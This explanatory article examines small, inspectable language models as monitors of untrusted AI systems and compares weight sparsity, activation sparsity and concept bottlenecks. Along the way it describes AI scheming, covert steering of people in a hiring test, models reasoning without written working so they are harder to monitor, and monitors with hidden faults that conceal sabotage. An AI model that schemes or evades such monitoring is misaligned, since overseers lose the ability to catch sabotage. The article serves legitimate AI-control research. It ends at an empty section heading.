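# Small transparent models as monitors for powerful AI systems

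## What is the idea of a small transparent monitor?

A small transparent monitor is a proposed safeguard for powerful AI systems. It is a small AI model, built so that people can inspect how it works, that checks the output of a much stronger model whose intentions they do not know. Suppose a software company has a strong model write 1,000 code changes a day, and its engineers have time to read ten of them closely. The small model scores every change by how suspicious it looks, and the engineers read the ten with the highest scores. If one of the 1,000 contains a deliberately hidden flaw, the company's chance of finding it before the code runs depends mostly on whether the small model ranks that change in the top ten.

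An *untrusted model* is a capable model that might be working against its users, so people have to check its output. The engineers can treat the strong model as untrusted without believing that it is malicious. Many untrusted models may be well behaved, but their operators cannot tell which. A *monitor* is a program or model that reads another model's output and scores how suspicious it is. A *trusted monitor* is one that its operators have grounds to believe is not working against them. The *audit budget* is the share of outputs that people can examine closely, here 1%.

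Monitoring in this general sense is already common. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. But the usual monitor is neither small nor transparent. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent, meaning one of the most capable systems available, review the actions and written reasoning of another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems behave as intended. That doubt applies to the monitor as much as to the model it watches.

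### Two grounds for trusting a monitor

Operators can trust a monitor because it is too weak to deceive them, or because they have looked inside it and found nothing that works against them.

People currently base their trust in a monitor on its weakness. The worry is scheming, which Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, define as knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The AI safety group Redwood Research says in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb…* that the easiest way to be sure an AI is not scheming is to note that it is too dumb to pull it off. A developer can test whether a model is able to scheme without knowing whether it intends to. One suggested test is a quiz on the strategy of deception and on the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code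 people review before running it. The developer first trains the model on similar questions, which makes it hard for the model to feign ignorance. If the model still does badly, it probably could not carry out a scheme.

Phuong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned this into a formal argument. They argue that to do severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a very able human, which they set at the 95th percentile. A developer can therefore argue that a model is incapable of such harm by showing that it lacks either one. They built eleven challenges for awareness and five for stealth, and consider the argument sound if a model passes fewer than nine of the eleven or fewer than four of the five, though they admit these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The models they tested, from early to mid-2025, passed three awareness challenges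 and two stealth challenges. But in a simulated hiring decision, people whose assistant was secretly steering them chose the weaker candidate 35% to 56% of the time, and two of Google's Gemini models steered people about as well as human researchers did.

This reason for trusting a monitor weakens as monitors become more useful. To notice a subtle flaw in code, a monitor has to understand the code nearly as well as its writer does, and it helps to know how someone would sabotage it. Tests for scheming measure similar abilities, so improving the monitor weakens the evidence that it is harmless. Operators could keep the monitor weak, but then the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the monitor and the model it watches, widens with every new generation of strong models. The essay *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* describes a ceiling on trust, above which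 nobody knows whether the arguments from inability still hold. It also predicts that no company will define this ceiling clearly, in part because models have already reached the top of several tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities.

Inability arguments have also relied on the assumption that a model cannot plan very far without writing its steps down, where people can read them. That assumption is also becoming less reliable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports an AISI measurement of how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. Astra is a frontier system, not a small monitor, but this trend is a risk for anyone who plans to upgrade their monitor every year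 and keep trusting it because it is weak.

Inspection is the proposed replacement because it does not require the monitor to be bad at anything. If people could follow how a monitor arrives at its scores and see that nothing in it serves another purpose, its ability would no longer be a reason to distrust it. They cannot do this with an ordinary model. AISI interviewed 25 experts for its report *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). Taylor, who summarised the report, calls methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop. Developers have started to deploy the simple methods, but the advanced ones are not mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

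The proposal is to use a monitor that is *transparent by construction*, meaning that people designed or trained it so that they can read its internal workings without separate tools to explain it afterwards. It should be small because reading it takes labour and because it has to run on every output. A small model is also likely to be weak, in which case operators can trust it both because it is weak and because they can inspect it. Inspection is worth the effort only when the monitor is too capable to be trusted for its weakness alone, so a central question is how large and capable a readable model can be. A competing view is that the effort is not worthwhile. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* predicts that companies will use their best models as monitors and validate them on planted test cases, because that takes less effort than establishing trust in each new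 model.

### What there is to read inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A *weight* is a number set during training. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest kind outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if such a neuron has weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and so an output of zero. A language model contains many millions of weights or more, and none of them is labeled.

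Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each position in the list is called a channel. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back into it. *Attention* moves information between tokens. For example, when a model processes a line of code that sends a variable to an outside address, attention can bring in the information, given forty lines earlier, that the variable holds a password. The neurons then process each token separately, using what attention has brought in. At the end, the model converts the stream into a prediction of the next token or, in a monitor, into a score.

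A *circuit* is the small set of neurons, channels and connections that produces one behaviour. In the password example, it might consist of the attention step that fetches the information, a neuron that activates when a secret and an outgoing connection occur together, and the connection from that neuron to the score. Searching for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer the network's computation from its parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as a bottom-up approach.

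A plausible explanation of what a neuron does can be wrong, so researchers test it by *ablation*. They switch the neuron off, or fix it at its average value, and see what changes. If the monitor's score still rises on code that leaks passwords, either the neuron was not causing the rise or another part can cause it too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply ablation to single weights. They search the full range of training text for inputs on which removing a weight changes the model's predictions. This breadth matters because a part may behave differently on examples the researcher did not study, and an inspector would most want to know about that behaviour in a monitor.

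Ordinary models are hard to read in this way. In a *dense model*, almost all the weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher." Single neurons may also mix concepts. A model can use more concepts than it has neurons, but most concepts are absent from any given piece of text, so training can give each concept a pattern spread over several neurons and let the patterns overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart and the model tolerates some interference. A space of thousands of dimensions holds an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. With overlapping patterns, one neuron might respond both to outgoing network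 connections and to French surnames, and an inspector who found only the first role would miss the second. Researchers disagree about how common such mixing is.

One remedy is to train the model with most of its weights held at exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They object that explaining a dense model after training may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose, and not only the model's own mechanism.

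### Small enough to check

The underlying idea is older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but feared that a legitimate user might write a program to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no basis for certifying the system. Anderson wrote that GCOS III, the supervisor program of a Honeywell machine, failed this last requirement because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A language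 model with 100 million weights, which is small by present standards, has over 300 times as many weights as GCOS III had instructions. The comparison is rough because a weight is not an instruction, but it suggests that even a small language model is far larger than a program Anderson considered too large to analyse and test completely.

Anderson also distrusted testing systems by attacking them. The Air Force had "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, but he pointed out that a team that failed might have missed a flaw, so its failure would leave the system's security unknown. He thought adding security to a finished system was equally hopeless. Applied to monitors, these judgements favour inspecting a monitor over testing its behaviour, and building it to be transparent from the start.

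Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed another version of the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, the design switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the design with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified component prevents it from changing, adding or deleting items and then checks that the output is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. The Boeing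 777 follows the same pattern. A complex new flight controller normally flies the aircraft, but it should stay within the limits where a simpler controller, derived from the 747, can keep the aircraft stable.

The article's argument for simplicity rests on a small model of reliability, which Foo sets out in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The chance that a component works without failure for a time $t$ is

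$$R(t) = e^{-kCt/E}$$

where $C$ is its complexity, $E$ the effort spent on developing it and $k$ a constant. Set $k$ and $t$ to 1. A component of complexity 1 that receives 10 units of effort is then 90% reliable. Divide the same effort among three independently written versions and let them vote, and each is 74% reliable and the majority 83%. Spend it all on a component one-tenth as complex and the figure is 99%. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Sha preferred one simple, reliable core to several complicated opinions.

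These precedents support making the monitor small more than they support making it a language model. Anderson's mechanism consults a list of permitted actions, and the sorting checker has an exact definition of "in order". When engineers cannot tell whether a controller's command is correct, Sha has them check whether it would keep the machine within its stability margin, and reject it if it might not. Nobody has defined a comparable boundary for code changes that are free of sabotage. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) proposes interpretable monitors for machine-learned controllers, but notes that a monitor may fail to recognise anything beyond its specification. A language model is useful as a monitor because it can react to a trick that nobody wrote down in advance, but for the same reason its operators have no complete list to check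 it against.

In 2021, alignment researchers proposed a related but more ambitious idea, which was to rebuild the untrusted model itself from parts that people understand. Developers would train a large model, use interpretability tools to describe what each component does, and then train a small replacement for each component to imitate a human following that description. In an image model, one replacement would find edges, and a later one would detect a car from the positions of wheels, windows and bodywork that earlier replacements had found. Choosing the size of the parts is difficult. People can understand each tiny part without understanding what the whole model does, but they may be unable to say exactly what a larger part computes, in which case the copy loses performance. The original model might also use concepts that no human has.

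A monitor does not have to match the model it watches, so the monitoring proposal avoids the hardest part of that demand. A search in December 2026 found no published test of a transparent-by-construction language model as a monitor. The evidence for and against the proposal is therefore indirect, and comes from separate work on transparent models and on opaque monitors.

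## How are language models made transparent by construction, and what does it cost?

Developers can build transparency into a language model by forcing most of its weights to zero, by letting only a few neurons be active at once, or by making its predictions pass through a layer of named concepts. A concept layer makes up about 4% of a model with 8 billion weights, while zeroing the weights multiplies the computation needed by 100 to 1,000. Much of the difference in overhead comes from how much of the model each method makes readable.

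To find how much readability adds to the cost of training and running a language model, researchers can compare a readable model with a dense one that predicts text about equally well. The usual measure of this ability is *loss*. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 86% would have a loss of 0.15.

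### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues use *weight sparsity*, which means setting most of a model's weights to zero. They trained models similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code. An ordinary training step changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After each step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights furthest from zero in each of the model's tables of weights and set the rest to zero. A weight of −0.9 might be kept where a weight of 0.02 would not, but a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

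Training begins with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of the run, until only about 1 in 1,000 remain in the sparsest models. The model also keeps only the largest quarter of its activations at each point in the network. It includes a table of how readily each token follows each other token. Without the table, the model would use many of its few connections to memorise common pairs. People can read the table without understanding the rest of the network.

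The model becomes easier to understand because connections are scarce. In a dense model, connections are plentiful, so training can freely spread one concept over hundreds of channels. If each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, spreading a concept uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training tends to give the concept its own neuron or channel.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks. Each gives the model a piece of Python that stops where one of two continuations is correct, and the model has to prefer the correct one. In one task, the program opens a text string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same kind. In another, the program creates a variable as either a set or a string, and some lines later the model must choose the operation that fits that type.

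For each task, they then looked for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. They attached a switch to every *node*, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. An optimisation procedure sets the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes left on low, and stops at the smallest set of nodes that achieves a loss of 0.15. The circuit's size is its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect the nodes left on.

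On average across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they switched off only the nodes in the circuit, and the model then did badly on the task. The small circuits were therefore sufficient for the task and necessary for doing it well.

#### A circuit that closes quotation marks

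The circuit for matching quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One detects the mark and is positive whether it is single or double. The other records the type and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each writes its result to the residual stream at the position of the mark.

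Many tokens later, when the model has to close the quoted text, an attention step retrieves the type of the opening mark. In attention, the current token has a number called a query, and each token in view has a key and a value. The model multiplies the query by each key, takes the exponential of each product, and uses the results as weights to average the values. In this circuit, the query is a positive constant, the key comes from the detector, and the value comes from the type neuron. As an invented example, if the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, the mark gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the others get 1 each, so 94% of the attention goes to the mark. If the mark's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the average is +0.94 or −0.94. The model predicts a double closing mark when the average is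 positive and a single one when it is negative.

Each circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuit for quotation marks was among the easiest. Its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 edges, and those in a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283. They doubt that people could trace either of these circuits without examples of the task.

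That matters for a monitor because inspectors want to find behaviour that nobody told them to look for, so they will have no examples of it. They would have to start from the weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have studied how many individual weights in such models people can explain.

#### Why zeros are expensive

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The extra computing at run time is a particular problem for a monitor, which has to read everything. If a software company paid $10 a day to run a dense monitor over its code changes, a weight-sparse monitor of the same ability would cost $1,000 to $10,000 a day.

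A model made mostly of zeros takes more computing time, partly because of how graphics chips work. They do most of their arithmetic in circuits that multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. On the widely used Nvidia H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model are scattered, so each block is almost all zeros, which the chip multiplies anyway. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower part of the chip. Gao and colleagues found that skipping them is worthwhile when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but it does not help much with training, because the procedure still calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep.

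Some of the inefficiency looks fixable. For example, many neurons in these models end up permanently inactive, and better training methods might reactivate them. But Gao and colleagues consider it impossible for sparse models to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each scattered weight to the right place.

Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves the trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. This happens because training can choose among more positions for the same number of connections, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them. But the added positions take more computing even though they hold zeros, and these models already need a lot of it. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model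 interpretable. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the computing needed for training and this limit on size as unsolved.

### Letting eight neurons be active at a time

*Activation sparsity* leaves the weights alone and limits how many neurons can be active on any one input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built small language models in which each layer of neurons computes

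$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one token. Multiplying it by the weights $V_{\text{in}}$ gives one sum for each neuron, and ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero. TopK then keeps the $K$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. If six neurons have results 5, 3, 0, 1, 4 and 2, and $K$ is 2, only the 5 and the 4 remain. Each remaining neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers from $V_{\text{out}}$ by its result and adds the product to the residual stream.

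Korznikov and colleagues trained all their models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by an AI model. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active for any token. A neuron that responded weakly to many unrelated things would rarely be among the eight most active, so training pushes each neuron to specialise. One neuron responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

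Readability was scored automatically. A language model described the text that most strongly activates a neuron, then used only that description to sort 20 new pieces of text, half of which activated the neuron. Averaged over 100 neurons, the sparse model scored 0.866 and a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, where guessing would score 0.5. Width alone does not explain the difference, because a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667.

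A good score shows that people can predict when a neuron is active, but it doesn't show what the neuron does to the output. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also looked for circuits. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were switched off, and a fifth when only those 11 were switched off. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts, and for 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability. The median was 12.

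These circuits include only neurons. The model uses ordinary attention, which keeps running while the researchers switch neurons off. An inspector would see a neuron that responds to hunger, but would have no readable account of how the information about Jack's hunger reached the last word. This is a serious gap for a code monitor, which would rely on attention to connect distant lines of code.

#### What the extra neurons cost

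Restricting activity makes a model worse at predicting text, and extra neurons can make up for it. To find the exchange rate, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and different values of $K$, including some with no limit. The loss approximately followed

$$L(M,K) = 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, the length of the residual stream. The main model has $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, for which the formula gives 1.44, close to the measured loss of 1.466. Both exponents are small. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%.

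Suppose a developer wants to go from 64 active neurons to 8 without any increase in loss. The product $M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$ has to stay the same, so the width must rise by the factor

$$\frac{M_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{64}{8}\right)^{0.015/0.038} \approx 8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$$

An eightfold cut in activity therefore requires only about 2.3 times the width. The estimate is rough, because the extremes of the two exponents' confidence intervals give values from 1.9 to 3.

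This comparison is between two sparse models, so it doesn't show how much more a sparse model needs than a dense one. The dense model that matched the main sparse model's loss had an $M$ of 4, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in each layer. It also has to calculate the sum for every neuron before it can pick the eight largest. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some large commercial designs already expand their layers by 8 to 64 times without a matching rise in computing, by using only part of each layer at a time. It is not yet known whether neurons would stay as readable in such a design. The widest model with 8 active neurons also wasted some of its width, since 23% of its neurons were almost never active, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

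A further experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests why dense neurons are so hard to describe. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs that follow "they", the words "again" and "in", and time expressions. This fits the idea of superposition and shows the effect in a model trained on real sentences.

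### Naming the concepts before the output

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that predictions pass through as a weighted sum of named concepts. The company Guide Labs used one in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model it released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's own report on the model, describes how it works.

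Steerling-8B begins with a transformer. An ordinary model would convert the transformer's final list of numbers at each position, $h$, directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The part $\hat{k}$ comes from about 33,000 known concepts, such as "investing" or "risk and danger". Each has its own fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly it judges the concept to be present. The part $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum over roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model developed in training and which have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the final step only multiplies and adds, the score of each token splits up in the same way:

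$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

where $W_y$ holds the final weights for token $y$.

A monitor built like this could itemise its suspicion score, so an engineer could quickly see what triggered an alarm. A code change might score 3.9, with +2.1 from "credentials", +1.4 from "network requests", −0.3 from "unit tests", +0.5 from unnamed concepts and +0.2 from the residual.

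The names come from a separate system, which extracted topics from millions of documents, merged them into a list and then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. Guide Labs trained the model to predict these labels along with the text. The labels apply to passages, not single words, so the model is given the information that a passage concerns investing but has to learn which part of it does. The training also discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones, and randomly drops the residual so that the model does not rely on it.

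#### How good are the labels?

The three parts always add up to exactly $h$ because the residual is defined as $h$ minus the other two. The sum would still be exact if all 33,000 names were shuffled at random. The case for readability therefore depends on whether the residual is small and the names are accurate.

The residual is fairly small. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. But that figure includes unknown concepts, which have no names and outnumber the known ones three to one, so the share from known concepts could be much lower. Guide Labs also tried smaller models without a residual, which forces everything through the concepts, but these models lost so much ability that the company kept the residual.

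Evidence about the names is mixed. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports a score of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which is the chance that the model gives a higher value to a random passage with a concept than to a random passage without it. The labels it has to match come from another AI system, so the company also asked people. Nine annotators looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the list incoherent or noisy. In a second test, people rated how well names fitted such lists, without knowing where the names came from. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. So the names are about as good as human ones, but better names would not fix the concepts that are incoherent.

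The forum user simulus raised a different objection in *simulus shortform*. Guide Labs trains the concept values to match labels, which could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts do not cause its decisions. More generally, once developers train a model to look right under some method of inspection, a good result from that method is weaker evidence, because training may have improved only the appearance.

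Guide Labs has a partial answer, since the concepts do affect what the model writes. The company picked 72 concepts at random and strengthened each one while the model was writing. An AI judge rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.03 without intervention and 1.07 with it, and it rose to 1.25 after the model was trained further to respond to such changes. Before that training, about a third of the concepts had not responded at any strength, which the company associates with rarer concepts.

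However, changing a model's judgement is harder than making its text mention investing more often. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B short descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised the ones in danger. It recognised 47 of the 132 dangerous cases, which a physician had written, and missed 85. They then changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger. The most effective change corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Changing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most effective change was to turn the danger concepts off, which should have made the model less alert if their names described what they do.

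This result does not prove that the labels are meaningless, because Steerling-8B was poor at the task to begin with, the version available then had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers judged its answers by searching for keywords. But the task resembles monitoring more closely than Guide Labs' own test does, because the model has to notice that something is dangerous. If the named concepts had caused its judgements, changing the relevant ones should have worked better than changing random ones.

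#### The price of the bottleneck

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. These are their percentages of correct answers:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
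| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or roughly 10%, below the other six models' average of 57.8. It beats two of them and is 16 points behind the best. The table cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to the bottleneck, because the models also differ in their training text and amount of compute.

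### Is transparency a growing tax?

Many researchers expect that making a model more readable makes it less capable, and that this loss of ability grows with model size. Gao and colleagues' results support this view. At a given model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss, and they could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems.

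Guide Labs reached the opposite conclusion by training pairs of models, one with the concept layer and one without, at several compute budgets. It did this for ordinary models, which write from left to right, and for models like Steerling-8B, which fill in gaps in blocks of text. It then measured how quickly the loss fell as the budget grew. For ordinary models, the loss was proportional to the budget raised to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For the gap-filling models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. Guide Labs describes these shifts as a small offset that does not grow with the budget.

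Guide Labs attributes the steeper slope for models with concepts to a handicap of the smallest ones, in which the list of concepts is larger than the network that uses it. In a model with 10 million weights, the list takes up about 89% of them. Taken literally, the exponents mean that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually be better, but Guide Labs does not claim this.

The conclusion also extends beyond the range of compute tested with paired models. The budgets listed for those models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², but the report describes no matching model of that size without the concept layer. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the smaller concept models. This shows that concept models scale predictably, but not how well a model without concepts would have done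 with the same compute.

Guide Labs could be right about the offset without refuting Gao and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by transparency. Gao and colleagues want to understand the computation itself, down to single neurons and weights, whereas Guide Labs wants to identify which concepts contributed to an output. Guide Labs uses an ordinary dense transformer to determine which concepts are present, and nothing in the design makes that transformer easier to understand. The company says its kind of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency", and it does not claim to have made every neuron or attention step understandable.

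The difference also explains why the bottleneck adds relatively less overhead as models grow. The concept layer grows in proportion to the width of the model, while the transformer grows roughly with the square of the width, multiplied by the number of layers. The concept layer's share of the weights therefore falls from 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B, and would be below 1% in a model as large as today's strongest.

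The unreadable fraction of the computation matters most in a monitor. Suppose a monitor with a concept layer has a hidden fault that keeps "credentials" at zero for certain files. The layer would correctly show that "credentials" contributed nothing to the score, and the file would look harmless to the engineer. The fault would be in the transformer, which the concept layer does not make readable. A concept layer helps engineers understand alarms and spot a monitor that reacts to the wrong things, but it does not give operators a reason to trust a highly capable monitor, which is what they wanted from inspection. Of the three methods, only weight sparsity is meant to make the whole computation readable, and it has the drawback that Guide Labs says it has avoided.

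Activation sparsity is an intermediate approach that makes the neurons in every layer easier to describe but leaves attention unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues' formula suggests a moderate penalty, but it is based on five-layer models with a vocabulary of children's stories, so it is weak evidence of whether the penalty would grow in larger models.

### How far behind the readable models are

None of these models is close to the strongest systems of late 2026. Gao and colleagues' tasks involve predicting the next token of a short piece of Python, and most of their models can take in only 256 tokens at once, fewer than many code changes contain. Korznikov and colleagues say that a model the size of theirs cannot represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or connections across long stretches of text.

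Steerling-8B is by far the most capable of the three, but it is still weak at the work a code monitor would have to understand. Before any training in following instructions, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and 11% of those in MBPP, a similar set. Guide Labs mainly blames a shortage of code in the training text, so a version made for code could do better. Steerling-8B also scored only 44% on school mathematics, which is far easier than the competition problems that GPT-6 Astra solves without written working.

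Gao and colleagues hope to extend their method to a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. They propose studying these models because their circuits could help researchers recognise similar ones in dense models. If the most capable of them were used as a monitor today, it would be six years behind the models it monitored.

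## How much of such a model can people actually read?

People have read a few circuits in weight-sparse models well enough to predict the mistakes those circuits make, but nobody has read a whole language model. Someone who calls a monitor "fully inspectable" might mean that every part of it is visible, that people understand some behaviours they chose to study, or that people understand everything it does.

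Anyone who has a model's weights can print all of them and record every neuron's activity on any input, whether the model is dense or sparse, but this alone is of little use. Understanding a chosen behaviour is more useful. For example, an inspector might be able to explain why a monitor's score rises on code that leaks passwords. But operators who want to trust a capable monitor need to know that no part of it serves a purpose other than monitoring, and for that they would have to understand the whole model.

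Understanding a whole model is still only a goal. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train "a fully interpretable moderate-sized model". The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic worked for years towards a full understanding of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

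### Reading one behaviour

The best evidence that people can understand a chosen behaviour comes from the circuit for nested brackets. In this task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit in which one attention channel is active at every opening bracket. An attention step averages this channel over all the tokens so far, and a later attention step checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model predicts two closing brackets.

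The circuit relies on an average rather than a count, so it should fail on long lists. Suppose the channel is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the circuit treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. If operators understood a code monitor this well, they could predict some of its blind spots instead of finding them by trial and error.

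Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to work out by hand because the circuits looked simple, but most of the connections around each one remained unexplained. The written explanation of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add 1,217 edges to the 283 around its main channels. Work on the quotation circuit covered 9 edges in a day. At that pace, one person would need about 1.1 million working days, or over 4,000 years, to work through a model with 10 million nonzero weights. This estimate is crude because the first circuits are probably the slowest and software could do much of the work, but people clearly cannot read such a model by hand.

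More complex behaviours may also be harder to describe. When Gao and colleagues announced their results, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large, and they acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

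### Why correct circuits can miss something

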